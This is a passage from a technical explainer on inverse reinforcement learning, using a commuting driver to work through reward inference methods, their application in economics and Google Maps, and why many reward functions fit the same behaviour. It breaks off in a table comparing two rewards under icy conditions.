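# Inferring human preferences from behaviour with inverse reinforcement learning: ambiguous rewards and rare situations

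## How a reward function is inferred from observed choices

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what a person wants from what they do. It takes a record of behaviour, such as the routes a driver took over several months, and produces a reward function, a rule that gives each situation and action a number representing how much the person wants it. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies the reward function and a computer searches by trial and error for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. That works for chess, where a win can count 1, a draw 0 and a loss −1. Nobody has a comparable formula for good driving or a properly cleaned table, so researchers use IRL to try to infer one from people who already do these things well.

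The problem of inferring rewards from behaviour predates the term "inverse reinforcement learning". The engineer Rudolf Kalman studied a version of it for control systems in 1964, and economists have estimated preferences from sequences of choices since the 1980s. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces both lines of work. In all of this work, behaviour is indirect evidence of the reward function, and several reward functions usually fit the same observations. Those observations include the least data on rare situations, where a wrong reward function may do the most harm.

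### A driver's choices as a Markov decision process

Take a driver who goes from home to work every morning. In IRL the person whose behaviour someone else observes is the demonstrator. The usual description of the demonstrator's problem is a Markov decision process (MDP), a model of step-by-step choice with five parts:

- States: the road segments the driver can be on.
- Actions: the turns open to the driver at the end of a segment.
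- Dynamics: the probabilities p(s′|s,a) with which action a in state s leads to each next state s′. A turn onto the highway puts the driver on the highway, but whether the road is clear or jammed is a matter of chance.
- A reward function r(s,a): here, say, −1 for every minute of driving.
- A discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step it lies in the future. With γ = 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of its face value. Studies of route choice can set γ to 1, because every trip ends.

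At the first junction the driver can take the highway or the side streets. The highway takes 10 minutes on nine mornings out of ten and 30 minutes on the tenth, when there is a jam. The side streets always take 14 minutes.

A policy, written π, is a rule that says which action the driver takes in each state, or with what probability. The value V(s) of a state is the total discounted reward the driver can expect from there on under the best policy. The action value Q(s,a) is the same total for a driver who takes action a now and chooses well afterwards:

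Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′), where the sum runs over next states s′

V(s) = the largest Q(s,a) over all actions a

These are Bellman's equations, which define the value of a state in terms of the values one step later. A computer can therefore start from a guess and apply them repeatedly until the values converge. For the driver at the junction, the highway has an action value of 0.9 × (−10) + 0.1 × (−30) = −12, and the side streets have −14, so the best policy is to take the highway despite the risk of a jam.

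### The inverse problem, and why not simply copy

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave the problem its standard form: given observed, optimal behaviour in an MDP, extract the reward function. In the simplest case the observer knows the whole policy and the reward depends only on the state. Write R for the list of rewards by state, P₁ for the table of dynamics under the policy's own actions, Pₐ for the table under some other action a, and I for the identity matrix. The policy is optimal exactly when, for every such a,

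(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

The factor (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the value of each state under the policy. The inequality therefore requires the policy's action to lead to next states whose average value is at least as high as under any other action. Oh's lecture slides, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, derive it from Bellman's equations in a few lines. A reward of zero everywhere also satisfies the inequality, a sign that the answer is not unique.

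Behavioural cloning is a simpler approach that copies the observed choices. It trains a model to predict a person's action from their situation, without assuming anything about what the person wants. For a routine task like the daily trip to work, that may be enough. IRL can also be used to copy behaviour. The algorithm in Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) performs close to the expert's level, as measured by the expert's unknown reward function, even though it may never recover that function.

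Inferring a driver's reward function, rather than just copying the driver's actions, helps a route planner handle new situations. Knowing that the driver turns left at a certain junction doesn't show how to reach the airport or what to do when the highway closes. If the planner knows the driver's penalty per minute and per turn, it can combine them with a new destination or map. It can also do better than the driver. If the driver misses the best exit one day in ten, a planner that copies the driver will miss it just as often, while one that maximises the driver's reward will take it every time. Both advantages hold only to the extent that the inferred reward is correct beyond the recorded trips. Rawat and Rust note that Ng and Russell also had a scientific motive. They saw reinforcement learning as a possible model of how people and animals learn, and a reward function is often a much shorter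 description of behaviour than a policy.

### Three assumptions about how wants become actions

Every IRL method needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function leads to behaviour. Suppose the driver took the highway on eight mornings out of ten and the side streets on the other two.

Under optimal choice, the driver takes only actions with the highest action value:

π(a|s) > 0 only if Q(s,a) = V(s)

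A driver who uses both roads must then be exactly indifferent between them. If the reward depends only on travel time, averages of 12 and 14 minutes are equally good only when each minute has zero weight, so two mornings on the slower road cancel all the evidence that the driver cares about time.

A Boltzmann-rational driver chooses better actions more often, but not always:

π(a|s) = exp(βQ(s,a)) / Σ exp(βQ(s,a′)), where the sum runs over all actions a′

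The rationality parameter β determines how strongly the driver's choices depend on the value of each route. At β = 0 the driver is equally likely to take either route, and as β grows the driver's choices approach optimal. With a reward of −1 per minute and β = 1, the probability of taking the highway is 1/(1 + e⁻²), or 88%. The observed 80% corresponds to a β of about 0.69.

Maximum causal entropy starts from another idea. The driver maximises reward plus a bonus for keeping choices random. Entropy, −Σ π(a|s) log π(a|s), measures how evenly the probabilities are spread, and the bonus is the entropy of each choice multiplied by 1/β. The best policy then has the same exponential form, with "soft" values in place of the ordinary ones:

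π(a|s) = exp(β[Qsoft(s,a) − Vsoft(s)])

Vsoft(s) = (1/β) log Σ exp(βQsoft(s,a)), where the sum runs over all actions a

Qsoft(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a) Vsoft(s′)

A smooth approximation replaces the maximum in Bellman's equations, so a state with several good continuations is worth more than a state with only one.

The Boltzmann-rational model and maximum causal entropy give the same probabilities at a single junction with no later decisions, but they differ over longer routes. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) describes three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share their first stretch of road. A Boltzmann-rational driver splits evenly at each fork, taking the separate route 50% of the time and the other two 25% each. Under maximum entropy, each route has a probability of one third. On the way back from B to A, the Boltzmann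 percentages change although the roads are the same. An observer using that model would therefore infer different preferences from identical habits, depending on where the forks are. Neither model closely reflects the systematic ways people misjudge and procrastinate.

### Maximum-entropy IRL, step by step

Gleave and Toyer (2022), in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call maximum causal entropy the most popular formulation of IRL. In its basic form, the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s,a) = θ·φ(s,a). Here φ lists measurable features, such as minutes of travel, left turns or miles of unpaved road, and θ holds a weight for each.

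Because the reward is a weighted sum, a policy's expected total reward is θ times its expected feature totals. A policy that matches the driver's feature totals therefore earns the same expected reward, whatever the driver's true weights are. This is feature matching, the idea behind Abbeel and Ng's result. Many policies match the totals, so the method picks the one with the highest causal entropy, which adds no preference beyond what the totals require. Solving this constrained problem with Lagrange multipliers gives the soft policy above, and the multipliers are the reward weights θ. By convention β is 1, so larger weights mean sharper choices.

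The computation is a loop:

1. Guess the weights θ.
2. Solve for the policy, working backwards from the destination with the soft equations.
3. Follow that policy forwards from the start and add up the feature totals it produces on average.
4. Subtract these expected totals from the driver's observed totals, move θ a small step in the direction of the difference, and return to step 2 until the difference vanishes.

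With minutes as the only feature, the driver's average is 0.8 × 12 + 0.2 × 14 = 12.4 minutes, counting jams at their long-run frequency. The fit starts at θ = 0, where both roads are equally likely and the expected time is 13 minutes, 0.6 more than the driver's average. With a step size of 1, the weight becomes −0.6 per minute, the highway's probability rises to 77%, and the expected time falls to 12.46 minutes. The next step changes the weight to −0.66. It settles at −0.69, where the model predicts that the driver takes the highway 80% of the time.

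Gleave and Toyer show that each of these steps also raises the likelihood of the recorded trips, so the loop performs maximum-likelihood estimation. This method does not require the reward to be a weighted sum of features. A neural network can represent the reward instead, but the feature-matching guarantee is then lost.

The word "causal" matters when outcomes depend on chance. The original 2008 method gives whole routes a probability proportional to exp(reward), and its approximation for uncertain outcomes multiplies this by the outcomes' probabilities under the dynamics. For the driver with a reward of −1 per minute, the highway gets a weight of 0.9e⁻¹⁰ + 0.1e⁻³⁰ and the side streets get e⁻¹⁴, so the predicted probability of taking the highway is 98% instead of 88%. The jam has almost no effect on the highway's weight, as if the driver could choose a clear road. Gleave and Toyer trace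 this risk-seeking bias to the formula, which can give a lucky route an arbitrarily high probability if its reward is high enough. Causal entropy removes the bias by counting only the randomness in the driver's own choices.

Ziebart and colleagues tried their method on 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, whose GPS traces covered more than 100,000 miles over 12 weeks. Their MDP treated the outcome of every turn as certain and represented the road network with over 300,000 states. It used 22 features to describe each route by road type, speed, number of lanes and kinds of turn. They fitted the weights on a fifth of the usable trips and predicted the routes of the remaining 7,403. On average, the predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the real one, compared with 77.3% for the Boltzmann-rational model and 72.4% for a model that always predicts the fastest route. Most of the improvement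 over the fastest-route model came from learning the drivers' preferences, and the choice between the two noisy behavioural models accounted for 1.5 percentage points.

### Keeping several answers, and asking for comparisons

Maximum-entropy IRL returns one set of weights. Bayesian IRL, which Deepak Ramachandran and Eyal Amir introduced in 2007, returns a probability for every candidate reward function. By Bayes' rule,

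P(r | data) ∝ P(r) × Π π(a|s, r)

where P(r) is the prior, the observer's opinion before seeing any behaviour, and the product runs over all recorded choices. Ramachandran and Amir used the Boltzmann-rational model for π. Suppose the observer considers two hypotheses equally likely at first: a minute costs the driver 1, or it costs 0.1. With β = 1 these predict the highway on 88% and 55% of mornings. Eight highway mornings out of ten are about three times as probable under the higher cost, so its probability rises from one half to three quarters. A hundred mornings in the same proportion would raise the odds to more than 60,000 to 1. Where no recorded choice bears on a feature, the product is the same for every weight and the prior stands unchanged.

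Keeping the whole distribution over rewards is computationally demanding. In 2022, Gleave and Toyer reported that Bayesian IRL had been demonstrated only in relatively simple settings such as small MDPs. Larger applications often keep only the most probable reward, which loses the measure of uncertainty that made the Bayesian version attractive.

A reward function can also be inferred from comparisons, in which a person looks at two outcomes, A and B, and says which is better. The usual model is the Boltzmann formula with two options, which gives the probability of preferring A as exp(βR(A)) / [exp(βR(A)) + exp(βR(B))], where R is the total reward of an outcome. Developers of language models train reward models in this way. People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a neural network learns to score answers so that those judgements are likely, and reinforcement learning then trains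 the language model to produce answers with high scores. Gleave and Toyer point out that, unlike observation, comparisons let the questioner ask about situations that never occur in the demonstrations. However, comparisons take more of the person's effort.

### The same mathematics in economics

Econometricians derived almost the same formulas from different assumptions. Dynamic discrete choice, a field shaped by John Rust's work in the 1980s, assumes that people always choose optimally but know things the observer does not. The reward of each action is r(s,a) plus a private term ε(a), which might reflect, for example, a parcel the driver has to drop off on the way. If the private terms are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a longer right tail, the expected proportions of choices exactly match the soft policy, with 1/β as the scale of the private terms.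 Rawat and Rust call maximum causal entropy IRL and these models "nearly isomorphic". Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, proves that the same reward and discount factor yield the same policy in both, so an observer cannot distinguish them from any number of recorded choices. The equivalence does not quite extend to Ramachandran and Amir's version, because it uses ordinary action values instead of soft ones.

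On the economist's reading, the driver was right to take the side streets on those two mornings because of the parcel, while on the other reading both choices were mistakes. A planner that always takes the highway would improve on the driver if they were mistakes, but would do worse on those mornings if there was a parcel. The claim that IRL can outperform the person it learns from therefore depends on an interpretation that the data cannot settle.

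Economists mostly infer rewards to predict how people would respond to untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the example of Denmark, where the tax on new cars has long been among the highest in the world and has varied too little for a purely statistical forecast of what a tax cut would do. Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues instead estimated Danish car owners' preferences from their behaviour under the existing tax, then simulated their behaviour under other taxes. They found that lowering the tax on new cars and raising the tax on fuel could leave most citizens better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions.

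### Route preferences in Google Maps

The largest published application of IRL also models drivers. In *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, Barnes, Abueg and colleagues (2024) modelled the world's road network as an MDP with 200 million states and trained on 110 million trips. Nearly all of their reward model's 360 million parameters are separate numbers for individual road links.

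At this scale, learning a reward is more practical than copying a policy because every destination defines a slightly different MDP. A single table of rewards, with one entry for each state and action, covers every destination, but policies would need a separate table of that size for each of the 200 million possible destinations. With a learned reward, Google can compute the reward for every road segment once, store the results, and use a fast search algorithm to find the best path for each request.

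The main result is a 16 to 24% improvement in route quality, measured as the share of suggested routes that exactly match the whole route the person took. For driving worldwide, this share rose from 42.8% under Google's hand-tuned baseline to 49.6%, a relative gain of about 16%. The 24% gain is for mopeds and other two-wheelers and comes from a test in selected metropolitan areas, because the researchers had no worldwide two-wheeler data.

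In nine test areas, Barnes and colleagues also compared behavioural models while holding the form of the reward fixed. For car trips, a method built on strictly optimal routes reached 46.8% exact matches, the Boltzmann-rational model 49.9% and maximum entropy 50.1%. Their own hybrid, which assumes that drivers weigh many alternatives over the next ten steps and then take the best route, did best at 50.3%. Among the models that allow for noise, the kind of noise made little difference to prediction. The form of the reward mattered more, as the hybrid reached only 45.5% with a simple weighted sum of road features. Much of the gain over that simpler reward comes from values specific to individual links, which don't help with a newly opened road.

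An exact match is also a test of prediction, and a reward can predict well without describing what anyone wants. The recorded trips came from people using navigation, so some of them were presumably following Google's earlier suggestions. In Nottingham, the map data marked a convenient road as private because of a gate, and Google Maps sent drivers on a long detour. The gate is almost never closed, and drivers regularly went through. Barnes (2023), in *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps*, reports that the system responded by placing a large positive reward on that segment. The routes improved, but the reward corrects an error in the map and is not evidence that drivers especially like that road.

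## Why many reward functions explain the same behaviour

Suppose an observer has watched the driver long enough to know the exact probability of every turn at every junction. The observer also knows the road network, the driver's discount factor and the correct behavioural model, and none of these will change. Infinitely many reward functions still fit the driver's behaviour. A reward function is identifiable if such data determine it uniquely. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe the reward function in IRL as only partially identifiable, because the data rule out some reward functions but leave families of others.

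A driver choosing between two actions at a fork in the road illustrates most of the ambiguity. Go leads home, earns a reward of 1 and ends the trip. Stay earns 0 and brings the driver back to the same fork one step later. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, going now is worth 1 and going one step later is worth 0.9 × 1 = 0.9, so an optimal driver goes at once. If g is the reward for Go and w is the reward for Stay, Go is best whenever g ≥ w + 0.9g, which simplifies to w ≤ 0.1g, and many pairs of rewards meet that condition.

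### Constant rewards and changes of scale

The pair g = 0 and w = 0 is one of them. If nothing earns any reward, every policy is optimal, including the one that takes the driver home each time. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no further observation of an optimal driver can rule out this explanation, because a driver with no preferences may do anything. An algorithm that always recognised an indifferent driver would have to misjudge a driver who wants to get home, since the two can behave identically. They therefore count any output as a success when the true reward is constant.

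The zero reward is a problem only if we assume the driver chooses optimally. A Boltzmann-rational driver with no preferences would choose Go and Stay equally often, so we can rule out the zero reward if the driver chose Go more often than Stay.

Multiplying every reward by the same positive number also leaves the best policy unchanged. Amin and Singh compare this to counting in cents instead of dollars, since an observer can't infer the unit from optimal behaviour. In the Boltzmann formula, the reward is always multiplied by β, so doubling the reward and halving β leaves the predictions unchanged. For the commuter who takes the highway on 80% of mornings, a penalty of 1 per minute with β = 0.69 and a penalty of 0.69 per minute with β = 1 predict the same choices. Knowing β would fix the scale of the reward. But if the observer only sets β to 1 by convention, a large weight on travel time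 may mean that the driver cares a lot about time or that the driver chooses very consistently.

Amin and Singh prove that adding a constant to every reward leaves the best policies unchanged in an MDP that runs forever, but it can change them in one that can end. In the fork example, the trip ends when the driver gets home. If each action there earns 1 more than before, Go earns 2 once, while waiting forever earns 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10, so the driver would never go home. The constant leaves behaviour unchanged only if the driver keeps collecting it after arriving.

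### Potential shaping

A less obvious change alters the rewards by different amounts in different places. Choose any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its potential, and define a new reward

r′(s,a,s′) = r(s,a,s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

This is called potential shaping. For example, take Φ(fork) = 5 and Φ(home) = 0. The reward for Go becomes 1 + 0.9 × 0 − 5 = −4, and the reward for Stay becomes 0 + 0.9 × 5 − 5 = −0.5. Go is still the best action, because going now is worth −4, while waiting a step and then going is worth −0.5 + 0.9 × (−4) = −4.1. The difference is 0.1, as before. But anyone reading only the new rewards would conclude that the driver hates arriving home and hardly minds waiting.

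The reason is that the added terms cancel along any route. Over the states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on, they sum to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … = −Φ(s₀)

Every potential after the first is added once and subtracted once, so it cancels out. Only the potential of the starting point remains, and it is the same for every route from there. At the fork, shaping lowers the value of every policy by 5, including the policy of waiting forever, whose value falls from 0 to −5.

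Shaping also leaves the choice probabilities unchanged for an agent that chooses noisily, following the Boltzmann formula. It lowers Q(s,a) by Φ(s) for every action in state s. This multiplies the formula's numerator and denominator by exp(−βΦ(s)), which cancels. Kang proves the same for the soft values used in maximum causal entropy models.

Shaping began in ordinary reinforcement learning, where programmers add intermediate rewards to help a computer learn faster and need to know which additions leave the best behaviour unchanged. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that positive scaling and potential shaping are the only changes guaranteed to preserve the best behaviour without further assumptions about the MDP. When the observer knows the dynamics, some other changes also preserve the best policy in that environment.

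Because of shaping, IRL can infer from the driver's choices how much the driver values an action together with everything that follows it, but not how that total divides between immediate and future rewards. If a coastal road leads only to a café, the driver may take it for the view or for the coffee. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, see separating immediate from future rewards as the fundamental challenge of IRL.

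### Next-state redistribution

When an action can have several outcomes, the driver chooses before knowing which one will occur. Only the average reward over those outcomes can then affect the choice. Next-state redistribution changes the rewards of the individual outcomes while keeping that average the same:

Σ p(s′|s,a) r′(s,a,s′) = Σ p(s′|s,a) r(s,a,s′), where the sums run over next states s′

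The commuter's highway is jammed one morning in ten and has an average reward of −12. The average would also be −12 if the reward were −14 for a clear road and +6 for a jam. A driver with those rewards would enjoy traffic jams but take the highway exactly as often as the commuter.

The less likely an outcome is, the more its reward can differ between reward functions that explain the same behaviour. Suppose a road has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash on each trip. If a driver's reward is −2 for an ordinary trip and −100,002 for a crash, the average is −12. A reward function that gives −12 in both cases has the same average, but it treats a crash as no worse than an ordinary trip. We cannot distinguish the two from recorded choices of that road, however many we have. An outcome that never happens can have any reward, because it doesn't affect the average.

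An extra assumption can narrow down which reward functions explain the behaviour. If a crash is equally bad for the driver on every road, and some roads are more dangerous than others, then the driver's willingness to take a longer, safer road is evidence of how bad a crash is for them. Without that assumption, the observer could redistribute the rewards on each road separately and still explain the same choices.

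Many analyses of IRL, including the one by Cao and colleagues, write the reward as r(s,a), which averages over the outcomes from the start. The ambiguity remains, but the notation hides it. The two crash rewards above become the same number, −12, which is enough for planning as long as the chance of a crash stays at 1 in 10,000.

### Changes that keep only the best action best

If the driver always chooses optimally, the observer learns which action is best but not by how much. At the fork with g = 1, Go is the only best action whenever the reward w for Stay is below 0.1. The observer therefore sees the same behaviour whether the driver finds waiting almost as good as going home (w = 0.09) or dreads it (w = −1,000,000).

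Skalse and Abate describe all such changes with one condition. Pick any new value ψ(s) for each state, then choose new rewards r′ so that

Σ p(s′|s,a) [r′(s,a,s′) + γψ(s′)] ≤ ψ(s)

with equality for the actions that were best under the old reward and strict inequality for all others. The function ψ can be anything, and so can the size of each shortfall. *Active Exploration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) separates these two freedoms: every reward that fits an optimal demonstrator consists of a shaping term plus a penalty, of any size from zero upwards, on each action the demonstrator does not take.

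A driver who makes mistakes at a known rate reveals more about their preferences than an optimal driver does. If the driver takes a bad road once in a hundred trips and a terrible one once in a million, an observer can use the two frequencies to estimate how much worse the second road is. An optimal driver takes neither, so the observer cannot tell which road is worse. The estimate is only reliable if the observer is right about how the driver's mistakes arise.

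### A reward that reproduces any behaviour

Under maximum causal entropy, there is a simple recipe for a reward function that fits any record in which every action has some positive probability. For each state and action, take

r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s)

the logarithm of the observed probability divided by β. Rawat and Rust call this the "trivial estimator". If the driver takes Go on 80% of visits to the fork and β = 1, the reward for Go is log 0.8 = −0.22 and the reward for Stay is log 0.2 = −1.61. The soft value of the fork is then log(0.8 + 0.2) = 0, and the same holds for every other state, because the probabilities in each state add up to 1. Looking ahead adds nothing when every state is worth zero, so the driver chooses on immediate reward alone and reproduces the observed percentages exactly.

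This reward explains nothing about the driver's behaviour, because it contains no more information than a copy of the policy. It amounts to claiming that the driver does things in proportion to how much the driver likes doing them. Yet it fits the behaviour perfectly, so a perfect fit is no evidence that we have found the true reward.

The same recipe leads to every other reward that fits. Cao and colleagues prove that, for any function v that assigns a number to each state, exactly one reward function produces the observed policy and has v as its soft value function:

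r(s,a) = (1/β) log π(a|s) + v(s) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) v(s′)

Setting v to zero gives the trivial reward. Setting it to the driver's real value function gives the real reward. Nothing in the policy indicates which v is right. At the fork, with 80% Go, β = 1 and a value of zero after arriving home, the formula gives g = −0.22 + v and w = −1.61 + 0.1v. Each row below predicts exactly the same behaviour:

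| Soft value of the fork, v | Reward for Go | Reward for Stay |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 1.22 | 1.00 | −1.49 |
| 6.09 | 5.87 | −1.00 |
| 16.09 | 15.87 | 0.00 |

More sophisticated algorithms have the same problem. In adversarial IRL, which Justin Fu and colleagues introduced, a classifier learns to distinguish the demonstrator's recorded actions from those of a policy, while the policy learns to imitate the demonstrator well enough that the classifier can't tell them apart. The score inside the classifier is supposed to serve as the reward. Kang shows that when training succeeds completely and the dynamics are deterministic, this score equals log π(a|s), which is the trivial reward again. The method then tries to split the score into a true reward and a shaping term, but the split is unique only under further conditions, including that the reward depends on the state alone and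 that the states are sufficiently connected.

### What noisy and optimal behaviour determine

Skalse and Abate determine exactly how ambiguous the reward is under each standard behavioural model, assuming finitely many states and actions. For a Boltzmann-rational driver with a known β, two reward functions produce the same behaviour if and only if they differ only by potential shaping and next-state redistribution. The same holds for maximum causal entropy. Economists already had an equivalent theorem for rewards written as r(s,a), which Kang traces to a 2002 paper by Thierry Magnac and David Thesmar.

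Skalse and Abate also show that two reward functions rank all policies in the same order exactly when they differ only by shaping, redistribution and positive scaling. So any two reward functions that explain the same noisy behaviour also rank all policies the same way. At the fork, going at once has a value of 1 under the original rewards, going after one step 0.9, and never going 0. Under the shaped rewards, the values are −4, −4.1 and −5, with the same order and the same gaps.

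The ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. Any reward function consistent with unlimited data from a noisy driver gives a route planner the same best policy as the true reward function. If the planner cannot compute that policy and must choose between two approximate ones, it will still choose the better one. This is true even if the reward function is wrong about how much the driver values arriving home. The guarantee holds only for the dynamics and discount factor under which the driver made the choices.

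Optimal behaviour gives a weaker guarantee. If the driver takes each of the actions tied for best at least some of the time, the data determine the set of optimal policies but usually little else. Suppose the highway is worth −12, the side streets −14 and an unpaved track either −13 or −1,000. An optimal driver always takes the highway, so a planner may learn either value for the track and will choose the highway in both cases. But if it compares two imperfect policies, one that sometimes uses the side streets and one that sometimes uses the track, it may choose wrongly. Skalse and Abate prove that reward functions with the same optimal policies can rank other policies differently in every MDP except those with one state and two actions.

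The condition about ties is necessary. If an optimal driver may pick one of several equally good actions and ignore the others, the zero reward again explains the behaviour, and a planner that maximises it need not go home.

### Comparing reward functions that look different

Because of these ambiguities, comparing two reward functions number by number is misleading. At the fork, the pairs (1, 0) and (−4, −0.5) rank all policies identically, even though their values are very different. A driver with the pair (0.001, 0) would go home, but one with the nearly identical pair (−0.001, 0) would rather wait forever.

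Skalse and Abate's solution is to standardise both functions before comparing them. One way is to choose a reference policy, calculate its value Vʳᵉᶠ under each reward function, and replace each reward by the average over next states of

r(s,a,s′) − Vʳᵉᶠ(s) + γVʳᵉᶠ(s′)

If the reference is "always stay", the fork has a value of 0 under the original rewards, so they don't change. Under the shaped rewards its value is −5, so the reward for Go becomes −4 + 5 = 1 and the reward for Stay becomes −0.5 + 5 − 4.5 = 0. The two functions are now identical. Dividing each function by its overall size then removes differences of scale, and an ordinary distance measures any remaining difference. Skalse and Abate prove that this distance bounds the worst-case regret both above and below, where regret is the true reward a planner loses by relying on the wrong function, relative to the range of rewards at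 stake.

Standardising means choosing one reward function from each family of equivalent ones. *Statistical analysis of Inverse Entropy-regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses it by least squares, weighting states by how often the demonstrator visits them in the long run. This gives an estimation method a definite target, but there is no more reason to think the chosen function describes what the demonstrator actually wants than any other in its family.

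### The economists' remedy: an action with a known reward

A policy contains too little information to determine the rewards behind it. With n states and k actions in each, there are n × k rewards to find. The policy gives k probabilities per state, but they add up to 1, so only n × (k − 1) of them are independent. As Cao and colleagues note, this leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state. A network of 100 junctions with three turns at each has 300 unknown rewards but only 200 independent probabilities, however many trips the observer records.

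Economists also treat the discount factor and the person's beliefs about the dynamics as unknown. For the same network, those beliefs would add a table of up to 30,000 probabilities. Rawat and Rust explain that researchers often fix the discount factor in advance and assume rational expectations, meaning that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, which researchers can estimate from the data. This leaves the same 100 missing numbers as before.

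To supply those, economists assume that they already know the reward of one action in each state, the anchor action. The other rewards then follow in three steps, which Kang sets out in full. With β = 1 and a reward of zero for the anchor action a₀:

1. The ratio of two choice probabilities gives the difference between two action values: log π(a|s) − log π(a₀|s) = Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀).
2. The soft value of each state satisfies V(s) = −log π(a₀|s) + γ Σ p(s′|s,a₀) V(s′). Everything in this equation except V is known, and it has exactly one solution.
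3. With V and the differences from the first step, the observer can work out every Q(s,a), and then every reward from r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γ Σ p(s′|s,a) V(s′).

Suppose the observer of the fork assumes that waiting has a reward of 0. The second step becomes V = 1.61 + 0.9V, so V is 16.1 and the reward for Go is about 15.9, as in the last row of the table. Now suppose the driver actually finds waiting unpleasant, with a reward of −1. Then V is 6.1 and the true reward for Go is 5.9. An error of 1 in the reward for waiting has led to an error of 10 in the reward for Go, because a driver who waits can wait again at every later step, and the discounted errors add up to 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

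Kang calls the anchor "a *normalization*, not a restriction". Rawat and Rust write that the assumption is "far from innocuous". Both descriptions are accurate. An anchor reward of zero is compatible with any pattern of choices, so the assumption never prevents the model from fitting, and the data can never disprove it. If the assumption is false, the estimated rewards will be wrong even though the model reproduces behaviour perfectly, and predictions about new conditions may be wrong too.

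The anchor assumption is also stronger than choosing the zero point of a thermometer, because it fixes a number for every state instead of a single number. It is most believable when an action has much the same consequences wherever the person takes it. Rawat and Rust cite work by Lee and colleagues (2026) on people who read serialised fiction one episode at a time. There the anchor is to stop reading, which has a reward of zero and ends the sequence. Even this could fail if readers' alternatives are more attractive at some points in the story than at others, for example because they reach the later episodes at the weekend.

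Another remedy is to restrict the form of the reward. The commuter's estimate of −0.69 per minute was unique because the model allowed only one feature and one weight. A shaped version of that reward would assign different amounts to different junctions, which a single weight on minutes cannot express. A milder restriction is that the reward depends on the state but not the action. Kang gives the exact condition for this to determine the reward up to a constant: for every non-constant potential, there must be some state in which the expected potential of the next state depends on the action. The condition fails if, at every junction, all turns lead to the same next place, because the driver's choice of turn then gives no information about how much they like different places. As with the anchor, the answer depends on the assumption. If the driver does care about the turns themselves, a reward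 based on states alone will be wrong.

### The feasible reward set

Instead of choosing one answer, an observer can keep all of them. The feasible reward set contains every reward function compatible with the observed behaviour under a given behavioural model. For an optimal demonstrator with policy π, *Inverse Concave-Utility Reinforcement Learning is Inverse Game Theory* (2024) defines it as the set of all r for which

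Qπ(s,a) − Vπ(s) ≤ 0 for every state s and action a

where Qπ and Vπ are the values of following π under r. In words, no single departure from the observed policy would have earned the driver more. Ng and Russell's inequality expresses the same requirement for rewards that depend only on the state.

The definition extends to people whose behaviour is not quite optimal. *Reward Compatibility* (2025) considers a demonstrator whose policy falls short of the best one by an amount between two known limits. The definition then includes every reward function under which the shortfall lies in that range.

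If the demonstrator is optimal, the reward functions that explain its behaviour are those that satisfy a set of linear conditions, so together they form a region with flat sides. Amin and Singh also limit each reward to a fixed range, which makes the region a convex polytope, the many-dimensional equivalent of a polygon. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) instead requires all rewards to be non-negative and add up to 1. This prevents rewards from being rescaled and excludes the zero reward, but it still allows a reward spread evenly over all states and actions, which makes every policy optimal.

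At the fork, if g and w can each lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the candidates fill a square, which the line w = 0.1g divides into two equal halves. Seeing an optimal driver go home once excludes one half, and seeing it again excludes nothing more. For the noisy driver who goes home 80% of the time, with β = 1 and no limits on the rewards, the feasible set is the line w = 0.1g − 1.59, which contains all four rows of the table.

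An algorithm that returns one reward function needs a rule for choosing it from the set, and that rule can add preferences the driver never showed. Ng and Russell proposed choosing the reward under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Within the square, the margin of Go over Stay is 0.1g − w, which is largest at g = 1 and w = −1. The algorithm would therefore infer that the driver dislikes waiting as much as they want to get home, although their true reward for waiting is 0.

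## Using a learned reward where the environment has changed

Any reward function that fits unlimited data from a noisy driver gives a planner the right policy, but only for the roads and discount factor under which the driver made those choices. An inferred reward is most useful when conditions differ, such as in another city, in winter, or after a junction's layout has changed. Under the new conditions, two reward functions that predicted identical behaviour can lead a planner to take opposite actions, even if the observer knows the driver's policy exactly and has the correct behavioural model.

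### A rare crash

Suppose that every evening the driver chooses between driving home and waiting at the office, and that either choice ends the problem. Waiting is worth 0.5. Driving gets the driver home with probability 0.99 and ends in a crash with probability 0.01. Two reward functions, A and B, fit the driver's choices equally well:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Arriving home | 1 | 0.97 |
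| Crashing | −1 | 1.97 |
| Waiting | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average for driving, 1% chance of a crash | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| Average for driving on ice, 50% chance of a crash | 0 | 1.47 |

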